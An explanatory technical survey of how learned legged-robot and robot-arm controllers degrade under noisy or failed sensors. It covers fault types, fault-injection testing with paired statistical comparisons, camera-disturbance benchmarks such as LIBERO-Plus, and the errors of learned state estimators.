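# Learned Robot Controllers with Noisy or Failed Sensors, and the Use of Ensembles to Find the Faulty Sensor

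## What a learned controller reads and how its sensors fail

A learned robot controller is a neural network, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers train it, usually in a physics simulator, by rewarding the behaviour they want. This method has become one of the most popular ways to make legged robots walk, and related methods steer cars and robot arms. The policy computes a command whether or not its sensor readings are right, so a biased gyroscope or a blocked camera can cause a fall or a crash. Control engineers have studied faulty sensors since the 1970s, at first using explicit equations that describe the machine. A trained policy comes without such equations, and much of the recent work adapts the older ideas to neural networks.

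A robot's proprioceptive sensors (joint encoders, gyroscope, accelerometer and foot contacts) measure its own body, and its exteroceptive sensors (cameras, depth sensors, lidar and GPS) measure its surroundings. A policy that uses only proprioception is called a blind policy, and most of the walking controllers in this section are blind.

### One control step

Suppose a four-legged robot runs its policy at 50 Hz, so each control step lasts 20 milliseconds. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training human-like gaits, uses this rate on all its robots.

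*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (Ji, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mini Cheetah, a light four-legged robot controlled at 100 Hz, obtains the quantities its controller reads. An inertial measurement unit fixed to the body measures rotation rate with a gyroscope and acceleration with an accelerometer, and an encoder in each of the twelve leg joints measures the joint's angle. The robot calculates other quantities from these raw readings. A filter inside the inertial unit computes the body's orientation, and the motor controllers compute joint velocities by subtracting successive joint angles.

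The speed of the robot's body over the ground matters a great deal for walking, but *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) notes that the real robot cannot measure it directly. A learned state estimator is a network that can infer such a missing quantity from the robot's existing sensors. The estimator of Ji and colleagues infers body velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the same scheme for velocity and contacts.

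The observation is everything the policy receives at one step. In the jumping robot's controller, the proprioceptive part has 42 numbers: three for the rotation rate, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, twelve joint angles, twelve joint velocities and the twelve outputs of the previous step. The observation also includes the operator's velocity command and, where there is a learned estimator, its estimates.

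The policy maps the observation to twelve numbers, one per joint. The controller scales them and adds them to the joint angles of a standing pose, which gives a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback rule, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, then turns targets into torques. *GaitSpan* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk and run, states the rule in its usual form:

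torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × measured joint velocity

The PD loop uses fixed gains, Kp and Kd, and runs much faster than the policy. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), the policy runs at 50 Hz and the PD loop at 1,000 Hz, so the loop updates the torque twenty times for each policy output.

A faulty joint encoder affects both the policy's observation and the torque calculation, because the PD loop also uses joint angles. With the gain of 17 N·m per radian that Ji and colleagues use, an encoder offset of 0.1 radians produces 1.7 N·m of unwanted torque even if the policy ignores that encoder. A gyroscope fault enters only through the observation, but it can stay there for several steps because many policies receive a short history of readings. In *LocoWM* (2026), a controller for a robot with wheels on its legs, the history covers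 six steps, so one bad reading stays in the observation for 120 milliseconds.

### Training, and what the observation leaves out

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A simulated robot acts, the simulator computes a reward at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. Ji and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, with 800 simulated environments. Their reward increases when the robot follows the velocity command and decreases for faults such as slipping feet and high torque. If any part of the robot other than a knee or foot touches something, the episode ends with a penalty of 10. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. It is used only during training, so it can use quantities that no real sensor provides. *LocoWM*, for example, gives the true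 body velocity to the critic but not to the policy. The estimator learns by ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator provides the true velocity at every moment.

Reinforcement learning theory starts from a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the controller has access to the current state. A problem is partially observable when the controller receives only an observation that does not fully determine the state. Two different states can then produce the same observation but require different actions. Walking is partially observable even with perfect sensors, because body velocity and ground friction are hidden. In principle, the best controller would keep a probability for every possible state, given all past observations and actions. Practical policies approximate this with a few past readings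 or with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Ji and colleagues tried a recurrent network and found no meaningful difference in performance, though they trained with noise but without sensor failures.

Missing readings leave the controller with even less information about the robot's state. Corrupted readings add the sensor's condition to the unknowns. A yaw rate of 0.3 rad/s can mean that the robot is turning and the gyroscope is healthy, or that the robot is walking straight and the gyroscope is biased by 0.3 rad/s. A single gyroscope reading cannot distinguish these cases, which call for opposite corrections. Training a policy only with healthy gyroscopes does not teach it to tell the two cases apart.

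### Noise and faults

It helps to write a reading as

y = x + n + f

where x is the true value, n is the noise of a healthy sensor and f is the error that a fault adds. In a healthy sensor f is zero. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, a study of failing sensors in cars, give formulas for several faults, and the first four rows of the table follow them. The causes are typical examples.

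| Fault | What happens to the reading | A physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | f = b, a constant | Wrong calibration, or a shift of the sensor's zero point after a knock |
| Drift | f = b(t), for example k·t, growing with time | A gyroscope that warms up; wear |
| Stuck value | y = C, hence f = C − x − n | Frozen electronics, or a driver that keeps returning its last value |
| Spikes | f = g(t)·s(t), with g equal to 1 at rare random moments and 0 otherwise, and s the size of the spike | A loose connector; electrical interference from the motors |
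| Outage | No usable y; software puts a substitute in its place | A cut cable, a flooded housing, mud on a lens |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − d) + n(t − d), with d the delay | A congested data bus; slow image processing |

Brandt and colleagues add three more: noise far above its healthy level, values clipped at a limit, and a wrong scale factor.

A bias adds the same error at all times, whereas the error of a stuck sensor depends on what the robot is doing. If an encoder freezes at the standing angle, its reading is almost exactly right while the robot stands still, and the fault shows only when the leg moves. The error from a delay also depends on motion, and is roughly the delay times the speed at which the true value changes. For a joint that swings 0.3 radians to either side twice a second, a delay of one 20-millisecond step causes errors of up to about 0.075 radians, more than the ±0.05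 radians of noise that Ji and colleagues add to joint angles in training. Shorter delays occur in normal operation. On their robot, the velocity values occasionally fail to update for one time step, a delay of 2 milliseconds, and they chose the noise ranges partly to cover this.

What a controller receives during a sensor outage depends on the value the robot's software substitutes for the missing reading. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) models complete failure by multiplying the reading by zero. For a gyroscope, zero is an ordinary value that means "not rotating". The sensor's average value, another standard substitute, looks just as normal. If the software holds the last reading instead, the outage becomes a stuck value. An outage is therefore easy to recognise only when the software also marks the reading as missing.

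Noise and bias need different remedies because averaging reduces only noise. Noise scatters around the true value, so errors partly cancel in an average. If the errors are independent, the spread of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging 25 readings cuts random error fivefold. A gyroscope bias of 0.3 rad/s stays the same however many readings are averaged. Averaging also adds delay. At 50 Hz, 25 readings take about half a second to collect, and their mean describes the robot as it was about a quarter of a second ago.

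The same distinction limits what training with noise can do. *LocoWM* adds random errors of up to 0.2 rad/s to the rotation rate during training, and Ji and colleagues add up to 0.1 rad/s. Policies trained this way learn to tolerate errors that change sign. A constant error of 0.3 rad/s is larger than either range and never changes sign. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) found that this error prevented a simulated Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, from walking in all 16 episodes.

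### Finding the faulty sensor and doing without it

Engineers divide the handling of a faulty sensor into three steps, which are noticing that some sensor is faulty (detection), identifying which one (isolation), and continuing safely without it (accommodation), for instance by substituting an estimate or slowing down. A robot can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, an alarm that detects a fault without isolating it may justify a stop, but it does not identify which reading to discard.

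All of this requires redundancy, meaning another source of information about what the sensor should have measured. Hardware redundancy means duplicate sensors. If two gyroscopes give different readings, there is a fault, but the readings don't show which gyroscope has it. With three, the faulty one can be identified because it differs from the other two, provided that only one has failed. Duplicates add expense and weight, and they tend to develop faults together because they are exposed to the same conditions, such as heat that shifts both gyroscopes' readings or a leak that floods both housings.

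Analytical redundancy checks a sensor against different sensors instead of a duplicate, using the physical relations between the quantities they measure. While a foot stands firmly on the ground, the angles and velocities of that leg's joints and the body's rotation rate determine how fast the body moves, and the accelerometer should agree with changes in that speed. If the foot slips, this relation no longer holds, and the sensors disagree even though all of them are working correctly. The check can also miss a fault when one reading is computed from another. Where motor controllers compute joint velocity from successive angles, a constant encoder offset cancels in the subtraction, so comparing angle with velocity cannot expose it.

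A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and what another source predicts for it. Residuals stay small in a healthy system, and a detector raises an alarm when one exceeds a threshold. Cao and colleagues, who tested their detector on simulated coupled oscillators and not on a robot, point out that isolating the faulty sensor is harder because it need not be the one with the largest residual. The bad reading also enters the model that produces the predictions, which distorts the predictions for healthy sensors. A large residual doesn't prove that a sensor is faulty either, since shoving the robot also produces unusual but correct readings.

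The prediction can come from an ensemble, a group of models that estimate the same quantity, such as five networks that each estimate body velocity. The ensemble's disagreement is the spread between these estimates, usually measured as their variance. Disagreement mainly tracks epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, because training pushes the networks towards the same estimates on familiar data, but they can still differ on unfamiliar data. It is a weaker measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and which more training data does not remove.

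Disagreement among the ensemble's members is therefore a plausible fault signal, but it can miss some faults. A spike or an impossible combination of readings may be unlike anything in training and make the members' outputs diverge. A biased gyroscope may look like a gentle turn, which the networks saw in training, so five networks that all use that gyroscope can agree closely and all be wrong.

### How often sensors fail in the field

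Designers of such a system cannot look up how often each sensor fails. The best-known field studies are two decades old and concern ground robots in search and rescue and military work. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) gathered 44 representative failures from 13 studies and put the mean time between failures of any kind at 6 to 20 hours. The most common physical sources of failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts with which a robot moves and acts. In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) used newer data to estimate a mean of 24 hours, and warned that such averages do not predict future failures. The causes also vary widely between studies. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, attribute 50% of failures to effectors in one study and 54% to control systems in another.

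Newer records cover more hours but still do not list sensor faults separately. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking inspection robot that needed 25 human interventions during 49 days at a research site. The mean time between interventions, excluding minor ones, was 78 hours. That figure seems to count calendar time, since the robot spent only 13 hours on missions. Several of the interventions were caused by a software bug that appeared when the computer overheated. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) logged 30 fault incidents in 660 robot-hours on a fleet of 96 manipulation robots. Nineteen began with computers or the network, and nine with hardware, a category that includes sensors, chassis, joints and batteries. Even if all nine were sensor faults, the rate would be one per 73 robot-hours. The log covers incidents that interrupted work, so it would probably not include a slightly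 biased encoder that the robot worked through.

*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, analyses the largest of these records, reports from 445 dives of the underwater robot Sentry, covering about 5,400 hours of operation. Of these dives, 43% departed from the plan in some way and 5.4% were aborted. In some cases sensors stopped reporting after flooding, and in others bad data from navigation sensors forced the crew to end the mission, but this paper also gives no separate rate for sensor failures. Language models did most of the sorting, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

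Evidence on how often sensors fail in legged robots is mostly anecdotal. Ji and colleagues, for example, cite permanent damage from foot landings as a reason to avoid dedicated contact sensors, but they don't give a count. Researchers who inject faults into a simulated robot therefore choose the mix themselves. Ziegler and colleagues say their 37 faults are a constructed stress test, not a sample of hardware failure frequencies. A success rate averaged over such a list depends on which faults the researchers included, so it doesn't measure the chance that a robot in service will stay on its feet.

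## Measuring how much a policy loses when a sensor goes bad

Fault injection is the usual way to measure how much worse a policy does when one sensor develops one fault. The tester corrupts that sensor's readings, most often in simulation, and compares the results with runs in which the sensor works. These tests cannot predict how often a robot will fall in service unless the failure rates of individual sensors are known.

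### The fault-injection procedure

The tester starts by listing every sensor and everything the software computes from it. On Mini Cheetah, one joint encoder supplies a joint angle, a joint velocity, inputs to the state estimator and the angle that the PD loop uses. The tester should corrupt the raw reading so that the fault reaches all of these. Overwriting one number in the observation leaves the other values correct, so the fault can look milder than it would be on the real robot.

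The next choice is the type and severity of each fault. Three severities are a sensible minimum: one inside the noise range used in training, one just outside it and one far outside. For a policy trained with gyroscope errors of up to 0.2 rad/s, these might be biases of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 rad/s.

Testing at a single severity can be badly misleading, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR*. They tested seven vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, they applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. When they removed proprioceptive readings, a model called TBD-VLA kept 37.7% of its healthy success rate, averaged over the three strengths. It kept only 0.5% at the strongest setting, so the two milder settings must have averaged about 56%.

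Onset times and durations also need to vary. A spike that lasts one 20-millisecond step tests whether a single bad command can topple the robot, while a bias that lasts until the end of the episode tests whether the robot can keep going despite it.

For each fault, the tester runs the policy twice from the same random seed, once with healthy sensors and once with the fault. The seed fixes the starting pose, the terrain and the timing of any shoves, so the two runs differ only in the fault. The fault injector needs its own random-number generator, because drawing extra numbers from the shared one would change the terrain or the shoves. Repeating the healthy run with the same seed tests whether the simulator is fully repeatable. If some outcomes differ between the healthy runs, a similar number of changes in the faulty runs is not evidence that the fault did harm.

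The results should record survival separately from task success. A walking robot survives if it does not fall, and succeeds if it also follows its velocity command or reaches its goal. A robot that stops moving when its gyroscope fails has survived but not succeeded, which may be acceptable in a warehouse but useless on a rescue mission. Total reward mixes the two measures, especially when it includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright.

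Finally, a test report should give the result for the worst sensor as well as the average. Chen and colleagues divide each model's success rate under disturbance by its healthy success rate. UniVLA, another of the seven models, kept 50.2% of its healthy success rate on average over all 22 disturbances, but only 2.3% under motion blur. Their average also gives vision more weight than proprioception, because ten of the disturbances affect vision and only three affect proprioception.

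### Why the onset time matters

A fault that is present from the first step tests whether the policy can work with a bad sensor at all. The robot starts in a stable pose, and every reading in the policy's history contains the same error. A fault that begins mid-episode also tests whether the policy can handle the change from good readings to bad ones. The robot is already moving, perhaps with two feet in the air, and has to continue from the state its earlier actions produced.

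The policy also receives different inputs when a fault begins mid-episode than when it is present from the start. With a history of six steps, the first five observations after the onset mix healthy and faulty readings. A bias that appears mid-episode can look like a sudden rotation of the body, whereas one present from the start never produces a jump. Stuck values differ even more, because an encoder that freezes at the start of an episode holds the standing angle, while one that freezes mid-stride holds the leg's angle at that moment.

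The harm a sensor fault does may depend on when in the stride it begins. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied policies for a simulated A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a small dog. During trotting and bounding, the reading that most influenced the policy's commands alternated between joint positions and body velocity within each gait cycle. A test that always injects an encoder fault at the same point in the stride would therefore miss any difference in harm between points.

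A clean comparison repeats the same actions in the runs with and without the fault until the fault begins, as *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does for changes in the scene. Some robots will fall before then. Those episodes fail in both runs and should stay in the count, but the tester should report how many there were, because they make the fault look less harmful than it is.

### Comparing episodes in pairs

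In this invented example, a tester runs a policy on 100 seeds, once with healthy sensors and once with a gyroscope bias.

| | Succeeds with the fault | Fails with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when healthy | 78 | 12 |
| Fails when healthy | 3 | 7 |

The success rate falls from 90% to 81%. In 85 episodes, the outcome is the same in both runs. In the other 15, the fault turns 12 successes into failures and 3 failures into successes. Such gains can happen by luck, for example when the bias pushes the robot onto a slightly different path that avoids a hole.

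The exact McNemar test uses only the 15 episodes that changed. If the fault made no difference overall, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of three or fewer gains in 15 tosses is

(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 = 0.018

The two-sided p-value is 0.035, twice the one-sided value, because it also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. By the usual 5% standard, the bias lowers the success rate. A standard comparison of two proportions, which treats the runs as 200 unrelated episodes, gives p = 0.07. It is less sensitive because it doesn't account for some seeds being easy and others hard in both conditions.

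The same nine-point fall can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on the number of losses and gains. With 9 losses and no gains, p is 0.004, but with 19 losses and 10 gains, it is 0.14. The two success rates alone don't show this difference, so a report should also include both counts.

A loss can be small even when its p value is small. In the example, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 2 to 16 percentage points. One hundred seeds are enough to show that the bias does harm, but too few to tell whether the harm is slight or serious.

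Testing more faults increases the risk of false findings. With the 37 faults in Ziegler and colleagues' stress test, a 5% standard would produce up to about two false findings even if no fault had any effect. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00135. A fault with no gains would then need at least 11 losses to count as harmful.

### Camera faults and LIBERO-Plus

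Many developers of vision-language-action models now use *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark for camera-driven robot arms. It extends LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which several models succeed more than 95% of the time. LIBERO-Plus varies viewpoint, image quality, lighting, background, object layout, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Of its 10,030 variants, 1,599 change the viewpoint and 1,601 change the image quality, under the label "sensor noise".

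The sensor-noise variants distort the camera images in one of five ways, each at five strengths:

- Motion blur smears the image along one direction.
- Gaussian blur imitates a lens that is out of focus. The standard deviation of the blur rises from 1 to 10.
- Zoom blur imitates a rapid zoom during the exposure.
- Fog lowers the contrast.
- Glass blur shifts pixels locally, as textured glass would.

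Despite the name, most of these resemble faults, such as a defocused or dirty lens, rather than the random error of a healthy camera. The list also omits frozen images and outages.

The viewpoint variants move the external camera back to as much as twice its original distance, swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. The small turns most resemble a fault in service, such as a knock to the camera mount, while a 75-degree swing is more like a new installation.

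The 2025 models differed greatly in which changes they could handle. π0 succeeded on 79.0% of the sensor-noise variants but only 13.8% of the viewpoint variants. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 75.8% of the noise variants and 56.4% of the viewpoint variants, but a version without the camera on the arm's wrist succeeded on only 10.4% of the viewpoint variants. Fei and colleagues tested outages separately by replacing images with black frames. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero. With only the outside camera black, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes, so the wrist camera provided redundancy.

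Newer models score much higher, but a flaw in the benchmark's software affects the comparison. In *LA-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the released evaluator adds the disturbance settings to the written instruction in 8,493 of the variants. A lighting test, for example, might end the instruction with "light 1", so a policy might fail because of the added text rather than the lighting. They re-ran several released models with the correct instructions. Their table includes world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

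| Policy | Type | Success, released instructions | Success, corrected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| StarVLA | Vision-language-action | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| La-JEPA L | World-action | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| NowWAM | World-action | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Fast-WAM | World-action | 51.5% | 70.8% |

The correction raised Fast-WAM's score by 19.3 points and left NowWAM's unchanged. Anyone who injects faults can make the same kind of mistake, so it helps to log exactly what the policy receives and check that only the intended input has changed.

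Scores for single categories are more useful for judging camera faults. The vision-language-action model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 69.7% on viewpoint and 84.0% on sensor noise. La-JEPA L, which trains with randomly hidden cameras, reached 86.4% and 94.6% with the released instructions. Its training images also included Gaussian blur, motion blur and fog, three of the five distortions in the sensor-noise test, so that score partly measures performance on familiar faults.

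The official rules, as *DIVA* (2026) describes them, allow training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and specify one run per variant. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on altered scenes, which these rules prohibit, its viewpoint score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. They had also removed variants that all or most of their models solved, reducing 14,000 candidates to 10,030. A score on the remaining set is therefore probably lower than it would be on a random sample of the same disturbances.

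The paired test can also compare two policies on the same variants. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports such counts for two versions of a new method, each against its own baseline, on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. In the viewpoint category, the first version solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and failed 9 that its baseline solved. The exact McNemar test gives a p value far below one in a billion. For the second version, the counts were 31 and 28 (p = 0.79), which is no good evidence of a difference.

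### Dependence on a sensor the policy does not need

A large loss under a fault does not prove that the task requires the sensor. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, showed this with five simulated robots that walk, hop or swim. They trained policies with several algorithms, including Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. For comparison they built a controller that uses no observation at all. It moves each joint along a sine wave:

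target angle = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

An optimiser chooses the amplitude a, the phase shift φ, the offset b and the two speeds at which θ advances. The controller is open-loop, meaning that sensor readings do not influence its targets, so the computer could calculate every target in advance.

With healthy sensors, SAC did much better than the oscillators on four of the five robots. It scored 4,514 against their 1,235 on the four-legged Ant, but 240 against their 356 on the Swimmer. Raffin and colleagues then corrupted only the first number in the observation, which they describe as a position. They added random noise of increasing strength, or replaced the number with zero or a constant 5. They plot SAC's performance without giving figures for the loss, and describe it as deteriorating rapidly under both noise and failure. Two of the other methods, PPO and a random search over linear policies,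 were more robust than SAC but also lost performance.

The oscillators lost no performance, because they do not use the corrupted value. However, their PD loop still used the simulator's correct joint angles, and a frozen encoder on a real robot would disturb it. Random pushes also reduced the oscillators' performance, since a controller without feedback cannot react to a push.

Raffin and colleagues then trained SAC with random noise (standard deviation 0.2) on the same number. This policy withstood the corruption much better. They conclude that it had learned to ignore the input, and that the ordinary SAC policy was highly sensitive to a sensor it did not need. This is probably because the number was always correct in ordinary training, so relying on it never lowered the reward.

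The oscillators alone would be weak evidence for this conclusion. With them, the robots can move without the sensor, but they mostly score far below SAC, and the sensor might account for some of the difference. The noise-trained policy is better evidence. The most direct test would be to train SAC without the first number and see whether it still reaches its healthy score.

### Ranking the sensors

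There are three common ways to rank sensors by importance, and they measure different things.

| Method | What the tester does | What the result measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Calculates how strongly each input affects the commands of a trained policy | Influence on the commands | A large change in a command need not cause a fall |
| Removal | Replaces one reading in a trained policy with a fixed value and runs the robot | This policy's dependence on the sensor | The result depends on the substitute value |
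| Retraining | Trains a new policy without the sensor | Whether the task can be learned without it | Another sensor may carry the same information |

Yu and colleagues used saliency and then checked the result by retraining. Their full policy received nine kinds of reading, 64 numbers in all. To score an input they used integrated gradients, a method that moves all the inputs from zero to their actual values in 25 small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how much each command would change if the input changed slightly. For input i at one moment, the score is

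G_i = Σ_j | x_i × (average over the 25 steps of ∂F_j/∂x_i) |

where x_i is the actual reading and F_j is the policy's j-th command. They set below-average scores to zero, added up the rest over the whole movement and averaged them within each kind of reading, so that twelve joint angles would not outrank three rotation rates simply by being more numerous.

Joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear velocity and rotation rate accounted for about 80% of the total importance. Joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions, foot contacts and the body's position made up the rest. For trotting and bounding, the policy also received a clock signal that marked the phase of the gait. When Yu and colleagues included this signal in the calculation, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor reading. This fits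 the success of the oscillators, which use only a clock.

They then trained policies with only the most important readings. These reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance in getting up after a fall, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding. Policies with only the five less important kinds of reading reached 11.7% of the full policy's forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. The first comparison does not fully isolate the effect of removing readings, because the reduced policies also began their training episodes from specially chosen poses, while the full policies began from random ones.

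The rankings can differ sharply for the same sensor. The reduced trotting policy did not receive rotation rate as an input and still performed almost as well as the full one, so retraining would rank the gyroscope as dispensable for trotting. Yet the gyroscope bias that Ziegler and colleagues injected stopped their simulated Go2 from walking. The comparison is only suggestive because the robots and policies were different, but the results are compatible, since a policy can learn to trot without a gyroscope and still come to depend heavily on one if it trains with a healthy one.

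Saliency can also underrate a sensor whose healthy readings are close to zero, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the reading. For example, a gyroscope's yaw rate is near zero when a robot walks straight, so its score is small even if the gradient is large and a bias would therefore change the commands a lot.

Retraining has the opposite weakness when two sensors carry similar information. Removing either one may barely reduce performance, which makes both look unimportant, although losing both would be serious. Yu and colleagues found that the important readings for getting up were correlated to varying degrees with all the others, which helps explain why the robot could do without so many of the others.

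For fault tolerance, it makes sense to combine fault injection with retraining. If a fault causes a large loss but a policy retrained without the sensor performs well, the problem lies in how the original policy was trained, and the engineer can remove the sensor or train the policy to work without it. If the retrained policy also performs much worse, the robot needs another source for the same information. Body velocity ranked among the four most important readings, but on a real robot it is an estimate, so a fault in a joint encoder or the inertial unit can reach the policy through it.

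## How learned state estimators degrade and how to contain their errors

Since no sensor measures body velocity directly, a walking robot has to calculate it. Adding up accelerometer readings over time gives a velocity but also adds up their errors. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² makes the velocity wrong by 0.1 m/s after one second and by 1 m/s after ten. In *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots*, Dellaert, Noh and colleagues (2026) take the classical approach of using the robot's foot contacts to limit this drift.

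### Where contact-based estimates fail

While a foot stands still on the ground, its leg gives the velocity of the body:

v = −(J q̇ + ω × d)

Here q̇ contains the joint velocities, J converts them into the foot's velocity relative to the body, ω is the body's rotation rate and d is the foot's position relative to the body. *MUSE* (Nistico, Soares and colleagues, 2025) averages the body velocities calculated from all the feet on the ground and passes the result to a Kalman filter. The filter keeps a velocity estimate and a variance that measures its uncertainty. It predicts the next velocity from the accelerometer and corrects the prediction with the leg measurement.

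The formula gives the wrong speed when the foot moves. A foot that slides backwards at 0.3 m/s adds 0.3 m/s to the calculated speed. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) notes that feet seldom stand completely still on real robots, and that a foot that rolls during contact makes the calculated speed too low. MUSE compares each foot's desired and measured motion. If they differ too much, MUSE raises the variance of the leg measurement so that the filter relies on it less.

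Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, studied a Go2 that partly drags its body over the ground when both hind legs fail. They used a network to estimate the robot's velocity because contact-based estimators can degrade badly in this situation.

Classical estimators can still track position well over a long walk. *A Proprioceptive-Only Benchmark for Quadruped State Estimation* (Nisticò, Soares and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on one recording of a four-legged robot that walked 296 metres in a canyon. One is an invariant extended Kalman filter, whose error equations do not depend on the current estimate, and another is a smoother, which re-estimates several recent states together.

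| Estimator | Position error over the route | Error per metre walked | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, without cameras or lidar | 2.27 m | 7.2 cm | 0.012 ms |
| Invariant extended Kalman filter | 1.41 m | 4.3 cm | 0.020 ms |
| Invariant smoother | 1.36 m | 4.3 cm | 0.11 to 0.58 ms |

Nisticò and colleagues call the velocity estimates accurate, but their table gives an error of about 0.87 m/s for all three methods. That error is close to a normal walking speed and hard to reconcile with 4 centimetres of error per metre. A mismatch between coordinate frames or clocks could explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, these velocity figures are a poor standard for judging networks.

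### Training the estimator and the policy together

In concurrent training, the policy receives the network's velocity estimate from the start, never the true velocity. After each batch of simulated movement, one update brings the estimates closer to the simulator's true velocities and another improves the policy. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, the estimator's loss is the sum of the squared errors for velocity and foot contacts.

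The policy can therefore adapt to the estimator's weaknesses, for example by learning to move more cautiously on slippery ground if estimates are poor there. Ji and colleagues compared this concurrent training with sequential training, in which the policy first learns with the true velocity and the estimator then learns from the finished policy's movements. In simulation, concurrent training reduced the error in estimated forward velocity from 0.060 to 0.024 m/s and the error in following forward commands from 0.136 to 0.111 m/s. They suggest that the policy learns to avoid states where the estimator is unreliable, but they did not test this explanation separately.

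On the real Mini Cheetah, a Kalman filter running alongside the network had a smaller error than the network in six of eight comparisons. Even so, the concurrently trained policy followed commands better in all six tests than a policy trained with the true velocity and then given Kalman estimates on the robot. The tests covered forward, sideways and turning commands on normal and slippery ground. This suggests that a policy benefits from training with its own estimator's errors, even when another estimator is more accurate.

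That practice covers only the errors that occur in training, which for Ji and colleagues did not include a lasting gyroscope bias.

### How a faulty reading spreads

If the gyroscope's pitch rate is wrong by 0.3 rad/s and the body is 0.3 metres above the feet, the term ω × d in the leg formula changes the calculated forward speed by 0.09 m/s. Averaging over the feet does not remove this error, because all of them are about equally far below the body. An error in yaw rate would largely cancel in a trot, because diagonally opposite feet are on the ground together. A network may not reproduce the formula exactly, but it learns from healthy data in which the formula often holds.

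Suppose the operator now commands zero speed, but the estimated forward velocity is 0.09 m/s too high. The policy pushes the robot backwards until the estimate reaches zero, when the robot is actually moving backwards at 0.09 m/s. The estimate then matches the command, so a monitor that compares only these two detects no fault.

The robot may also begin to lean or step differently. Meanwhile, the gyroscope indicates a steady rotation although the direction of gravity hardly changes, a combination that does not occur in training data from healthy sensors. Training does not determine the network's output for such inputs, so the estimate can shift further and cause the policy to make another wrong correction.

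A change in movement can harm an estimator even when every sensor works. *PRIMO* (2026), a paper on estimating the motion of humanoid robots, notes that the learned estimator Legolas became much less accurate when the robot ran a different policy from the one used in training.

Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, observed a policy following a drifting position estimate on a real humanoid, a Unitree G1 performing a 43-second dance. A version trained with ordinary random noise completed the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying the robot. Shehata then trained it for another 10,000 iterations with errors that imitated drift. The new version followed the drift visibly less and danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds before it fell.

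In simulation, the second version's position error rose from 0.13 to 0.53 metres, as expected if it relied less on the position estimate. The hardware evidence is weak because there were few trials, the floors differed and the second version had trained for longer. Later versions, trained without the simulated drift, completed performances of almost ten minutes, but in recordings the robot finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point.

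### A network that predicts its own variance

An estimator can have a second output for the variance of its own error. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) gives the usual loss for one training example, which follows from assuming that errors have a Gaussian distribution:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the true value, μ the estimate and σ² the predicted variance. The first term penalises an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalises a large variance. Over many similar examples, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. For an estimator with a typical error of 0.05 m/s, the best variance is therefore 0.0025 m²/s².

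An error of 0.3 m/s gives a loss of 15.0 with that variance, but −0.7 with a variance of 0.09. The loss therefore strongly discourages overconfidence, but only on examples in the training data. If none of those examples has a biased gyroscope, training never penalises the network for predicting a small variance when the gyroscope is biased.

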